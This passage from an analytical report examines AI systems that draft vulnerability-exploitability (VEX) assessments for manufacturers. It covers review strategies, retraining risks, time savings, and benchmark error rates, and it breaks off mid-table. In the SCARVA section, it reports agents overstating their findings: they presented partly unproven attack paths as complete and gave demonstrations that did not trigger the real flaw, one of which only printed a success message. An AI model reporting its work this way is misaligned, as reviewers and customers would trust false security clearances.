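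Red Hat's exploit intelligence product for customers, by contrast, "automatically declares" a vulnerability not exploitable, according to the company. Its description mentions "human-verifiable proof" but no step at which a human has to verify it. A customer who wants human review would have to add it before the VEX file suppresses the alert.

| Company | What the AI drafts | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
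| Siemens Healthineers | Full assessment of a supplier's vulnerability in one product | A product cybersecurity expert |
| NVIDIA | Summary and VEX label for each CVE in a container | An analyst, then a peer reviewer |
| Novanta | Severity score where no official one exists | An engineer, for critical, high and lower-confidence results |
| Elastic | Public advisory and draft severity score | Product security, with the product's engineers |
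| Salesforce | Judgement on a researcher's report, and a response | A security engineer |
| Red Hat's customers | Status, justification and VEX file | No approval step described |

Only Siemens Healthineers and NVIDIA describe their own staff reviewing AI-drafted decisions on whether a known vulnerability affects a product. Novanta's scores influence which vulnerabilities get attention, but a score alone does not clear a product. Elastic and Salesforce start from reports about their own software and often must first establish that the reported flaw exists.

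### Choosing which drafts to review

A team that cannot read every draft needs a rule for choosing which ones to read. To compare the possible rules, suppose the AI produces 1,000 drafts, labeling 100 "affected" and 900 "not affected", and 18 of the 900 are wrong.

| Review rule | Information needed | Cases nobody reviews | Drafts read | Wrong "not affected" drafts among those read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
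| Every draft | None beyond the draft and its evidence | None | 1,000 | 18 |
| Only "affected" | The drafted status | Every cleared product | 100 | 0 |
| Only "not affected" | The drafted status | False alarms | 900 | 18 |
| Only uncertain cases | A reliable sign of uncertainty | Confident mistakes | Varies | Varies |
| Random 10% | A complete list of drafts | 90% of all drafts | 100 | About 2 |

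The last column counts the mistakes that pass in front of a reviewer, who may still accept some of them.

Siemens Healthineers and NVIDIA say that experts review every draft. In principle, no draft goes unreviewed, but a fixed number of experts will have less time for each one as the volume grows. Reviewing all products for one notification together could save some time, because much of the background is the same. However, an expert may then approve the whole group and overlook the one product with an unusual configuration.

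Experts can also review only the drafts with a certain status. Checking just the "affected" drafts takes little time, but it misses every case where the AI wrongly cleared a product. Experts would find all of those cases by checking just the "not affected" drafts, though this takes nearly as long as reading everything.

The justification lets a team choose more precisely which drafts need expert review. A program can check "component not present" against an accurate inventory. Checking the claim that existing protections stop an attack requires someone who knows the device, so a team could send all drafts with that justification to an expert. The Intel case would have gone to an expert under this rule.

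Novanta selects cases for expert review partly by severity, so its rule misses a serious vulnerability that the AI confidently rates as medium or low. On vulnerabilities with official scores, the AI matched the official severity category 88% of the time, but Novanta does not say how many of the other 12% it rated too low. The AI also searches technical references, and if any of them contained the official score, the test was easier than the real work.

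**Reviewing only uncertain cases** depends on recognising uncertainty, and CVE-LLM has no status to mark it. A common way to detect uncertainty is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers differ. This would probably reveal little here, because Ghosh and colleagues saw no change in the results when they varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

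Comparing notifications with the archive is a more promising way to decide which ones need an expert. The model performs worst on notifications unlike any older one, so the team could measure how closely each notification resembles past ones and send the least similar to an expert. This would follow the advice about "first time human investigation" without relying on the drafted status. The team could also send experts the notifications that combine several vulnerabilities, which made up about 10% of the test data and which the model handled less well. Neither method would catch a familiar vulnerability in a product that has lost one of its protections.

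Newer systems have a status for uncertain cases. NVIDIA's current workflow uses "unknown", and SCARVA uses "potentially affected". An expert can review those drafts first, but the rule still misses any wrong draft with a definite status.

**A random sample.** A sample finds few individual mistakes. Its value is that it estimates how many there are among the drafts that nobody reads, including the confident ones. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a sample of 100 contains no mistakes at all about 13% of the time:

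0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

A sample of 300 drafts without a mistake is more informative, because a true error rate of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 1,000 mistakes in every 100,000 drafts. The estimate also requires reviewers to reach their own conclusions before they see the draft, because otherwise it measures how often they object to the draft rather than how often the draft is wrong.

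A sensible combination would send experts all "affected" drafts, all unfamiliar notifications and all clearances that rely on a device's protections, plus a random sample of the rest. None of these manufacturers has published results for such a combination, so a team would have to use its own sample to estimate how many mistakes still get through.

### Retraining on accepted drafts

Both Siemens Healthineers and NVIDIA train their models on the results of review, so the next version can learn from reviewers' corrections. But if a reviewer accepts a mistake without checking, the next version may learn it as if an expert had written it.

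In NVIDIA's published process, approved exemptions enter the training data along with edits. The 2025 CVE-LLM paper mentions only corrected assessments and does not specify whether drafts that experts accepted unchanged also enter the training data. If they do, a wrong clearance could spread quickly from one product to others with the same notification, because Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the model's errors to repetition of its training text. They removed exact duplicates for the same software before training, but this would not remove the same mistake in another product.

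Mistakes could also spread between business units. Units word their assessments differently, and Ghosh and colleagues found that this causes errors when most of the examples for a notification come from another unit. A unit that approves many drafts without checking them would contribute many examples and could influence the drafts that more careful units receive.

Unchecked drafts can distort the measured accuracy as well. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. Reviewers check half of its drafts and correct every mistake they find, but accept the other half unread. If the team then measures the model against the approved assessments, it finds:

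(0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 100%) = 95%

The model appears to have improved by five percentage points, although it has not changed. The apparent gain comes from mistakes that are now recorded in the archive as expert decisions.

If the team left out all accepted drafts, the training data would consist mostly of cases the model got wrong and would no longer resemble the normal workload. It would be better to keep the original draft, the approved version and a note of what the reviewer checked. The team can then train on accepted drafts that have a recorded check, and test each new version of the model on assessments that experts wrote without AI. Siemens Healthineers has many of these from before the first trial, but it will need new ones as products change.

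### Updates after approval

After a company approves an AI system following a successful trial, the system's drafts can still change, even if nobody retrains the model. CVE-LLM takes attack conditions from a continuously updated database. Elastic refreshes its copies of the weakness and attack catalogues on a schedule. Switching NVIDIA's newer workflow to its "relaxed" mode makes "not affected" labels more likely.

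Changes to the instructions can also have unexpected effects. Elastic's agent at first suggested memory-corruption categories for flaws in programs written in Go, a language that largely prevents such errors, so the team told it to avoid these categories for Go and similar languages. The published instructions make an exception when a report points to native code, which is outside the language's protections. Without it, the correction could have introduced a new mistake.

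Of these companies, only Novanta reports running validation tests whenever it updates its prompts or models. Others describe tests before first use or during development. Salesforce tested a separate agent for security alerts on historical cases before putting it into production. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) describes an agent for incoming bug reports that the company calibrated against 3,300 real reports. Companies could reuse the same cases to test each update, as long as the new version has not been trained on them.

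In this test, an overall score can hide an increase in wrong clearances. For example, the old and new versions could each make 60 mistakes in 1,000 cases, so that both are right 94% of the time. If the old version wrongly clears 30 products and raises 30 false alarms, while the new one wrongly clears 50 and raises 10, the update has added 20 wrong clearances. The team should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately and read every case in which the status changed.

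Siemens Healthineers trains an open model on its own hardware, so it can keep an old version running until the new one passes. Novanta's assistant uses a model from an outside provider, which may withdraw it on its own schedule. In either case, the team should record the model version, instructions and settings with each approved assessment. If the team later discovers a fault in one version, it can find and reopen the assessments drafted with that version.

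## How much faster the work becomes

In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues wrote that CVE-LLM works about 200 times as fast as a human expert. In 2025, they put it at 50 to 100 times. Both figures compare how long the model takes to draft an assessment with how long an expert takes to make one without AI. They leave out the time experts spend reviewing the drafts, although the company relies on that review. With review included, the work is probably closer to twice as fast, or less, unless experts leave most drafts unread.

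### What the published figures compare

The 2024 paper reports the average time experts took per assessment, based on 500 assessments. The 2025 paper reports the average for 7,000 assessments and also the median, the time within which half of them were finished. The table lists these figures alongside a speed figure from NVIDIA.

| Comparison | Slower | Faster | Ratio | Published claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
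| Expert (mean) and CVE-LLM, 2024 | 229 s | 1 s | 229 | About 200 times |
| Expert (mean) and CVE-LLM, 2025 | 194 s | 1 s | 194 | 50 to 100 times |
| Expert (median) and CVE-LLM, 2025 | 58 s | 1 s | 58 | 50 to 100 times |
| Agent Morpheus on 20 CVEs, one at a time and in parallel | 2,842 s | 305 s | 9.3 | 9.3 times |

The 2025 claim fits the median but not the mean, and Ghosh and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at the range.

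The model answered all four requests within one second. The status and justification took 0.04 seconds, the internal comment 0.20, the customer comment 0.19 and the environmental vector 0.32, for a total of 0.75 seconds. Before the team adopted vLLM, a program that runs language models more efficiently, the same requests took 8 seconds.

NVIDIA's reported 9.3-fold speedup compares two ways of running the same AI workflow on a container with 20 CVEs, not the AI with human analysts. Running the checks in parallel cut the average time per CVE from 142 seconds to 15. NVIDIA also writes that Agent Morpheus reduces the work "from hours or days to seconds", but gives no measurement of how long its analysts took before. The parallel run still took five minutes for the container, and the analyst and the peer reviewer still had to do their work.

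*Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) reports that a system for producing VEX statements automatically cut processing time tenfold compared with manual assessment. This figure covers only processing time, so a manufacturer that adds human review should expect a smaller gain.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Preliminary Security Risk Analysis* (Esposito and Palagiano, 2024), an Italian study using data from 2023, compared a model with human experts. The researchers worked with a company that serves civil and military customers. They trained GPT-3.5 on 100 excerpts from the company's past risk analyses, then gave about 40 new excerpts to the model and to seven experts. Both had to answer "yes" if an excerpt contained a security risk, "no" if it did not, and "more" if it lacked enough information.

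The tuned model finished the set in 18 seconds with 4 errors. The experts took between 6 minutes 52 seconds and 15 minutes 25 seconds, so the model was 23 to 51 times as fast. Only one expert, who had 45 years of experience, made fewer errors than the model: he made none and took almost 13 minutes. The fastest expert made 10 errors, and GPT-3.5 without the extra training made 19.

The study is mainly of historical interest, because the model is several generations old and the task was much simpler than a full assessment. Esposito and Palagiano suggested using the model as a "copilot" for experts, but they did not time experts using its answers.

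### Quick assessments and slow ones

The large gap between the mean and median assessment times at Siemens Healthineers limits how much time the AI can save. Half of the assessments took 58 seconds or less, but the mean was 194 seconds. The quicker half therefore contributes at most 29 seconds to the mean, or 15% of the experts' total time. The slower half must average at least 330 seconds per assessment.

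If CVE-LLM took over the quicker half of the assessments completely, with no human review, the experts would have half as many to make, but at least 85% of the hours would remain. If the CVEs that do not apply to a product are mostly the quick cases, the savings in hours could be much smaller than one would expect from the number of drafts. Neither paper breaks the times down by status, so an outsider can't tell whether they are.

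The five experts who labelled the cases in VEX-Bench took roughly 30 minutes per case, according to Shi and colleagues, which is about 31 times the median time at Siemens Healthineers and 9 times the mean. At least one other person then reviewed each label.

The difference probably comes from the task. The VEX-Bench annotators had to search a large, unfamiliar code base, while an expert at Siemens Healthineers already knows the device and can often reuse a standard comment. An expert can recognise a familiar situation and record the answer in 58 seconds, but can hardly trace a function through source code in that time.

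The coding agents in VEX-Bench had a limit of 10 minutes per case, and 98.2% of their runs finished in time. Nearly all runs therefore took at most a third of the annotators' time, not counting any review. AI can save much more time for a team whose assessments usually take half an hour than for one whose assessments take a minute.

### Adding the reviewer's time

A simple formula gives the speed-up of the whole process:

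S = h / (m + q(r + e·h))

The letters stand for:

- h, the time an expert needs without AI;
- m, the time the model needs;
- q, the share of drafts that an expert reviews;
- r, the time one review takes;
- e, the share of reviewed drafts that the expert has to redo from the start.

The 2025 CVE-LLM paper supplies most of the numbers. An expert takes 194 seconds on average and the model takes one. A redo rate of 14% corresponds to the share of drafts in regular use whose status did not match the expert's. The paper gives no review time, so the example assumes 60 seconds. If experts review every draft:

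S = 194 / (1 + 60 + 0.14 × 194) ≈ 2.2

If they review one draft in five:

S = 194 / (1 + 0.2 × (60 + 0.14 × 194)) ≈ 10.5

The next table repeats the calculation for other review times.

| Time per review | Every draft reviewed | One in five reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3.3 | 15.6 |
| 60 seconds | 2.2 | 10.5 |
| 120 seconds | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 180 seconds | 0.9 | 4.6 |

With no review, the result is 194 in every row, the raw ratio for the mean. Most of the headline gain therefore depends on how much people leave unreviewed.

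Improving the model has a limited effect on the speedup. If every draft were correct and experts still spent a minute on each, the process would be 3.2 times as fast instead of 2.2. Making the model answer instantly would leave the speedup at 2.2 times.

Reviewing an AI draft can also take more time than the draft saves. With these numbers, the AI saves time only if the review takes less than about 166 seconds. If an expert could make the assessment in 58 seconds, the limit falls to about 49 seconds. An expert who carefully checks a draft about a familiar flaw could therefore have finished sooner by writing the assessment from scratch.

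The higher figure for partial review also does not account for mistakes in unread drafts, because the formula has no penalty for them. If 14% of drafts have the wrong status and experts review one in five at random, about 112 wrong statuses per 1,000 drafts go unseen.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer recognises every wrong draft and that redoing one takes as long as a new assessment. Correcting a draft may take less time if only one field needs changing, or more if the reviewer first spends several minutes on a convincing but false explanation. Siemens Healthineers produces its drafts in a daily batch, so the model's running time delays the result slightly but uses no staff time.

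The outlook is somewhat better for work like the VEX-Bench cases. If an expert needs 30 minutes per case without AI and 5 minutes to check an agent's evidence, and has to redo the same 14% of cases, average staff time falls to just over 9 minutes per case. That is about 3.3 times faster, even with every draft reviewed.

The most important unpublished number is how long the human review takes. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) describes a tool that drafts CVSS severity metrics, explains each value, and finds similar past vulnerabilities for the analyst to compare. The draft takes about 26 seconds of computing time, and the search for similar cases takes another 85. Eight security practitioners used this material to choose metric values for 40 vulnerabilities. They found most of the evidence useful and turned to the past cases mainly when they felt unsure. The study recorded their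 ratings but not how long they took, so it doesn't show whether the extra material shortens a review or just gives the analyst more to read.

### Trials of people working with AI

Neither Siemens Healthineers nor NVIDIA has published how long its complete process takes. The best available measurement comes from a related task, in which an AI agent in Microsoft's security product sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the agent with 167 professional security analysts, who each judged 25 emails.

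He randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict and reasons for each email, with the suspected malicious emails at the front of the queue. The third group saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had chosen it.

All the analysts went through their whole queue. In normal use, analysts see only the emails that the agent classifies as malicious, and the agent closes the rest. Bono calculated that, under those conditions, analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. About 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails the agent classified as harmless, and 17% from its verdicts and explanations.

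When Bono counted the whole queue, the analysts with AI took only 11% less time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The same people with the same tool were 6.5 times as productive when they did not have to read the "harmless" pile but barely faster when they did, which agrees well with the formula.

The 6.5-fold gain also depends on favourable conditions. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, and only about 12% of them were malicious. With a less accurate agent, the gain fell to 3.1 times when 20% of the emails were malicious, and to between 2.0 and 2.6 times when 30% were. A larger share of malicious emails leaves more for people to read. In VEX-Bench, 29% of the cases are truly affected. A product security team with a similar share might gain much less than 6.5 times, even if it never opened a "not affected" draft.

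*DealsFlow* (2026) directly measured the time for full review in a small test outside security. It describes an AI system that researches start-ups applying for venture capital and writes a report on each. Two analysts handled 20 applications. For each application, one analyst worked by hand and the other used the AI's report.

Analysts took 44.7 minutes on average to complete an assessment by hand. With the AI system's report, they took 18.9 minutes to read it, check its sources, correct it and complete the assessment, which made their work 2.4 times as fast. Checking and correcting the report took half of that time. The system also ran for about 6 minutes before the analyst could start, so anyone waiting for the result got it only 1.8 times as fast. The test did not compare the analysts' conclusions, so part of the time saved could have come from less thorough work.

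Larger studies of security work have found smaller gains. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) collects such results to estimate whether AI pays off in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. In one randomized trial, analysts worked 22–26% faster with AI, although experts were about 26% slower with it on one task. In records from live operations, AI use was associated with incidents being resolved in about 30% less time. But in another study, participants found it harder to correct an inaccurate draft than to write their own.

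From these results, Casoria and colleagues assume that a task with AI, including the checking, takes 75% of the original time. In their main scenario, the analyst discovers a wrong answer only at the end and then repeats the whole task by hand. This gives the same formula as the one above when experts review everything. With a redo rate of 14%:

S = 1 / (0.75 + 0.14) ≈ 1.1

The 60-second review assumed earlier is therefore optimistic. Together with the model's one second, it takes only 31% of the average expert time at Siemens Healthineers. A review that took 75% of that time would save almost no time overall. Under the same assumptions, a model that is right less than 75% of the time makes the work slower.

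Casoria and colleagues also simulated which improvements would make AI profitable. For each, they estimated the largest initial investment that would still pay off with high confidence, as a share of normal operating costs. For the most accurate models with little uncertainty, it was about 10%. Letting analysts recognise wrong answers immediately raised it to 20%, and letting the AI work without routine checking raised it to 80–90%. The price of the model hardly mattered, probably because models cost so much less than analysts' time. The most expensive agent in VEX-Bench cost $1.08 per case on average, while half an hour of a mid-level analyst's time costs $39 at the rate Casoria and colleagues use.

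They also calculated how a missed attack would affect this profit. In a centre with 1,000 alerts a day that relies on an accurate model without routine checking, one additional breach about every seven years would cancel the savings, assuming an average US breach cost of $10.22 million. A wrong "not affected" status has different consequences for a device manufacturer, but the manufacturer should also subtract the cost of missed mistakes from the value of the time it saves.

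AI can also increase the number of items people have to review. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared security testers looking for weaknesses with and without language models. The group with AI produced 173% more findings that expert judges accepted, but the judges had to examine 411 candidate findings instead of 139, an increase of 196%. The reviewers' workload grew slightly faster than the useful output. A product security team would see a similar increase in review work if AI drafted assessments for products that nobody had time to consider before.

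### The hours behind 1.7 million assessments

That situation is probably already normal at Siemens Healthineers. At the average expert time, the 1.7 million assessments a month would require:

1,700,000 × 194 seconds ≈ 92,000 hours

This would take about 570 people working full time, at 160 hours a month each. At the same average time per assessment, the 208,000 expert assessments in the company's archive would have taken only about 11,000 hours over all the years it covers.

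The company can't save 92,000 hours a month by using AI, because its experts never worked those hours. Without AI, most combinations of product and notification would probably get no individual assessment. The main benefit may be that every combination now gets at least a draft, which is valuable if the drafts bring affected products to an expert's attention.

Under the assumptions above, reviewing all of those drafts would still take about 41,000 hours a month, or some 260 people. Reviewing one in five would take about 8,200 hours, or roughly 50 people. A manufacturer should calculate this figure for its own products before it promises that an expert will see each draft.

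A trial could supply the missing numbers with little effort. The team would record how long experts take on comparable cases with and without AI drafts, including time for corrections and any second reviewer. It should report quick and slow cases separately, because drafts could slow down the quick ones even if they save time on average. It should also check accuracy with and without drafts, since a reviewer who accepts every draft at a glance would finish fastest.

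### How soon customers benefit

When a vulnerability affects a product, assessment takes up only a small part of the customer's wait for a fix. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, found that the time from a vulnerability report to a fix has not changed noticeably. Chrome's developers took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders between 2020 and 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. They took 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder.

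Chrome's developers repair their own code, whereas a device manufacturer may have to wait for a supplier's patch and then test it on the device. If the wait lasts several weeks, saving two minutes on the assessment makes no practical difference. Faster assessment can help the team reach an affected product earlier if its notification would otherwise have spent days or weeks in a queue.

When a vulnerability does not affect a product, a faster answer can spare a hospital from investigating a scanner alert or taking a device out of use as a precaution. However, a busy team is also most tempted to publish these "not affected" drafts without reading them.

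## How often the AI is wrong, and in what ways

Published error rates for AI-drafted assessments vary widely, and much of the variation comes from the choice of cases and measures. CVE-LLM assigned a different status from the expert in about 6% of archived cases and 14% of cases in regular use. The best coding agents in VEX-Bench got the status wrong in about 11% of cases. In SCARVA, agents working alone scored between 56% and 67% on a measure where marking every product as not affected scores 50%.

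### How to read the scores

GPT-5.5's results in VEX-Bench make a convenient example. Shi and colleagues ran each agent three times on 75 cases, 22 of them truly affected. The percentages they report for GPT-5.5 correspond to these average counts per run:

| | AI found it affected | AI did not |
|---|---|---|
| Truly affected | 16 | 6 |
| Truly not affected | 2 | 51 |

The usual measures follow from these four numbers:

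- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the AI got right: (16 + 51) / 75 = 89%.
- Recall is the share of truly affected products that the AI labelled "affected": 16 / 22 = 73%.
- Precision is the share of "affected" labels that were correct: 16 / 18 = 89%.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is low if either of them is low. Here it is 80%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on affected and unaffected products: (16/22 + 51/53) / 2 = 84%.

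Recall is the most important measure for wrong "not affected" statuses, because it falls whenever the AI fails to label an affected product "affected". Accuracy can be fairly high even when recall is zero. An agent that answered "not affected" in all 75 cases would be right in 71% of them but find none of the affected projects, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

Shi and colleagues also count a run without a usable answer as a mistake, so some of GPT-5.5's six misses may be failures to answer. A reviewer would notice those more easily than a wrong clearance.

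### CVE-LLM on archived and new cases

Ghosh and colleagues score the status, justification and environmental vector with micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all labels before calculating F1. When each case has exactly one status, every mistake counts as both a wrong label and a missed label, so precision and recall are equal, and micro-F1 over both statuses is the same as accuracy.

For comments, ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that the texts share in the same order, even with other words in between, relative to the length of the texts.

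| Output | Archive test, 2025 | Two-month trial, 2024 | Regular use, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Justification | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Internal comment | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Customer comment | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Environmental vector | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Ghosh and colleagues call the results in regular use comparable to those on the archive, but the share of mismatches for the status rose from 6% to 14%, about 1,400 of the 10,000 assessments they compared. The 14% rate is still an improvement on the 17% in the earlier trial.

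The paper does not report how many of these mismatches were false alarms and how many were affected products the model missed, or how many products were truly affected. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 were. The model could have found all of them and raised 1,400 false alarms, or missed all of them and raised 400. Its accuracy would be 86% either way, but its recall would be 100% in the first case and zero in the second. Marking every product "not affected" would have been 90% accurate. A manufacturer therefore can't tell from the published figure whether the "not affected" drafts are safe to leave for later.

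The justification score, 0.95, is puzzlingly higher than the status score. Only "not affected" assessments have a justification, so a wrong status should normally make the justification wrong too. The score probably covers only some of the cases, perhaps those where the model and the expert agreed that the product was not affected. Ghosh and colleagues don't explain the difference, so it would be risky to assume that 95% of all drafts have the right justification.

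The comparison with other systems is also hard to interpret. Llama3-70B with retrieved examples scored 0.25 on the status, although random guessing between two answers would score about 0.5. Many of its responses probably matched neither permitted label, in which case the score reflects how well it followed the format as much as how well it judged the status.

### Errors in the comments

In their 2024 paper, Ghosh and colleagues show several faulty comments in a table, next to the expert's version of each. The last column gives the ROUGE-L score for each pair, calculated word by word.

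| Expert's comment | CVE-LLM's comment | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| ".NET 7.0 is not deployed and utilized in the product." | The same sentence, but with ".NET 6.0" | 0.90 |
| "Component will be updated in future release of product." | "Component is updated to the latest version of GEC agent." | 0.32 |
| "CoreMedia, WebRTC is not utilized in the product." | "Technology component is not deployed." | 0.31 |
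| A future patch or version may fix the issue | An attacker can exploit the flaw only in "prohibited" use cases | 0.09 |

The .NET comment has the highest score because nine of its ten words are right. The wrong word makes the comment about different software, so a customer who asked about .NET 7.0 would learn nothing about it.

The second comment concerned a flaw in an add-on for the Apache web server. The expert wrote that an update would come in a future release, but the model wrote that the component was already up to date and named an unrelated program. The model's comment scored slightly higher than the third, which omitted the names but reached the right conclusion.

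ROUGE-L is a poor guide to how serious an error is, because harmless rewording can lower the score while some of the most misleading comments still score close to 1. A score of 0.79 for customer comments therefore does not mean that 21% of them are wrong.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest checking the names in each comment after the model has written it. An ordinary program could compare component names and version numbers with those in the notification and the SBOM. That would probably catch ".NET 6.0" and the unrelated agent, but not a false claim that someone has already fixed a correctly named component.

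### Missed cases and false alarms in VEX-Bench

VEX-Bench, published in September 2026, takes its cases from popular projects on GitHub. Shi and colleagues looked for proposed code changes that mentioned a CVE and altered the project's list of dependencies. They did not treat such a change as proof that the project was affected, because developers often update a library for other reasons. The final set covers 67 CVEs in 35 projects.

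The next table lists the nine models, ordered by the average number of affected cases they missed, followed by two ordinary scanners.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Missed, of 22 | Justification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 76% | 88% | 2.7 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 68% | 76% | 5.3 | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 89% | 73% | 6.0 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 75% | 68% | 7.0 | 76% |
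| GLM-5.1 | 84% | 78% | 68% | 7.0 | 75% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82% | 75% | 67% | 7.3 | 73% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 71% | 75% | 55% | 10.0 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82% | 79% | 53% | 10.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 63% | 41% | 13.0 | 59% |
| OSV-Scanner | 33% | 27% | 77% | 5 | – |
| Trivy | 39% | 26% | 59% | 9 | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 have nearly the same accuracy and similar F1 scores (82% and 80%), but their mistakes are very different. Opus missed fewer than three affected cases per run and raised about six false alarms, while GPT-5.5 missed six and raised two. On these figures, a manufacturer that worries more about missing affected cases than about the extra work of false alarms would choose Opus, even though GPT-5.5 is slightly more accurate.

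The difference is uncertain because each affected case changes recall by 4.5 percentage points. The standard deviation of recall across the three runs was 7 points for Opus and 9 for GPT-5.5, or roughly two cases.

Ordinary scanners did much worse. OSV-Scanner flagged 62 of the 75 cases, and 45 of these alarms were false. Flagging every case would have given a precision of 29%, slightly better than either scanner. Tracing function calls helped only a little. Govulncheck, which does this for Go programs, can only analyse a project that builds successfully, so it completed 19 of the 30 Go cases. It found two of the seven affected ones.

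All nine models were worse at justifications than at statuses. GPT-5.5 was the only one to exceed 70% on macro-F1, which averages the labels' F1 scores so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Part of this weakness comes from the labelling rules. Shi and colleagues examined five cases in which GPT-5.5 answered that an attack required a certain configuration, but the official label was "code not reachable". In four of them, both explanations were true, and the answer counted as wrong only because the instructions gave the other label priority. Claude Opus 4.6 more often called unreachable code vulnerable, which is a false alarm under any labelling rule.

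The programming language also made a difference. Four representative agents averaged a status F1 of 81% for Go and 71% for Python. Project size mattered less, and the two strongest agents kept a status F1 of about 85% on the largest code bases.

### Confident mistakes in SCARVA

SCARVA, which Barsch and colleagues published in November 2026, has 54 cases, all involving C or C++ software. In 18 of them, an attacker can exploit a known flaw in a library through the application. In another 18, the library has a known flaw that an attacker cannot exploit through the application. The last 18 are a control group, in which the library has no known flaw.

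The next table shows each model's success rate in these groups without feedback from a second model. The last two columns give balanced accuracy when "potentially affected" counts as affected (the cautious rule) and when it counts as not affected (the relaxed rule).

| Model | Exploitable flaw | Flaw not exploitable | No known flaw | Cautious rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | 57.4% | 96.3% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 71.3% |
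| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 81.5% | 9.3% | 59.7% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.1% | 88.9% | 25.9% | 59.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 78.2% | 33.7% | 59.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 35.2% | 87.0% | 75.9% | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.4% | 75.9% | 14.8% | 57.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.5% | 66.0% | 12.6% | 57.6% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.7% | 88.9% | 25.9% | 55.6% | 71.8% |

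Most models did worst on the control group. They either reported a vulnerability that did not exist or answered "potentially affected", which the cautious rule treats as an error in this group. Under the relaxed rule, Claude Opus 5.5 moves from last place to third and Claude Haiku 5.5 comes first. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how a team treats uncertain answers. The relaxed rule gives higher scores, but it clears products that the agent was unsure about.

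The results for exploitable flaws are more worrying, because the models missed between 26% and 65% of them. The cautious rule counts "potentially affected" as a success in this group, so a miss usually means that the agent gave a definite "not affected" answer. A team that sent only uncertain drafts to a reviewer would not have caught those answers.

OpenAI's safety filters caused a small part of the errors. Of the assessments that Barsch and colleagues examined by hand, the filters flagged seven, all by GPT-5.6 Terra or Sol, and stopped most of those early. Anthropic had given the team special access for security work but OpenAI had not, so the results are not a fair comparison of the two companies.

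Barsch and colleagues also read 96 assessments in detail. In 37 of them, the agent treated its failure to find something, such as a dangerous function call, as evidence that there was none. The agents also overstated some attack paths. Of the 14 they presented as complete, 11 had at least one step that the agent itself had marked as "likely" rather than proven.

All 18 "affected" answers in this sample came with an attack demonstration, but only one demonstration triggered the flaw in the actual application. Most of the others tested a small imitation of the vulnerable code, and one only printed a success message.

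### Wrong versions and wrong descriptions

An agent can also reason correctly about the wrong version of the software. In 32 of the 96 assessments, the application was actually affected. In nine of these, the agent examined a newer version of the source code, in which the developers had already fixed the flaw, and concluded that the application was not affected. In one case, the application used OpenSSL 1.1.1m, but Gemma 4 read the code of OpenSSL 4.0.

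This mistake was easy to make because neither the instructions nor the supplied repositories restricted the agent to the right version. Barsch and colleagues expect stricter limits to largely prevent it. A manufacturer could give the agent only the exact source code of the shipped product. This precaution matters most for old devices, whose software may be many versions behind the current code.

A wrong description of the flaw can mislead a model in a similar way. In *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025) asked three models how an attacker could exploit each of 500 serious CVEs. In one version of the test, they gave the models the description of a different CVE with a similar number.

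The models generally accepted the wrong description and based their answers on it. One question was about CVE-2024-5756, a database flaw in an email plugin for the website software WordPress. After reading the wrong description, Gemma 3 explained how to attack a different plugin, one for digital publications. When given no description, it invented a flaw in VMware's server software.

Fayyazi and colleagues also used the models' internal representations of words to estimate how much each answer depended on the supplied text. This estimate could usually show whether an answer was based on a proper description or only on generic information. It could not show whether the description was right or wrong, because the models relied on both kinds to a similar degree. A draft that closely follows its source may therefore be about the wrong vulnerability.

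The three models were small or medium-sized and are now fairly old, so current agents may detect such a mismatch more often. The models also could not look anything up during the experiment. Still, any system that retrieves text can use an ordinary program to check that the CVE number and component in the retrieved description match those in the notification.

### Why VEX-Bench and SCARVA disagree

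Claude Opus 4.6 was right 88% of the time in VEX-Bench, while its successor Opus 5.5 scored 56% in SCARVA. These figures come from different measures and different cases, so they don't show that newer models are worse.

By SCARVA's measure, balanced accuracy, Opus 4.6 scores about 88% in VEX-Bench and GPT-5.5 about 84%. VEX-Bench has no control group, since every case starts from a real CVE in a dependency. SCARVA's eight models score between 61% and 78% under the cautious rule when its control group is excluded, which removes much of the gap between the SCARVA and VEX-Bench scores, but not all of it.

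Barsch and colleagues tested whether the method explains the rest by running VEX-Bench's procedure on their own 54 cases with two models:

| Model and procedure | Balanced accuracy | Exploitable flaw | Flaw not exploitable | No known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
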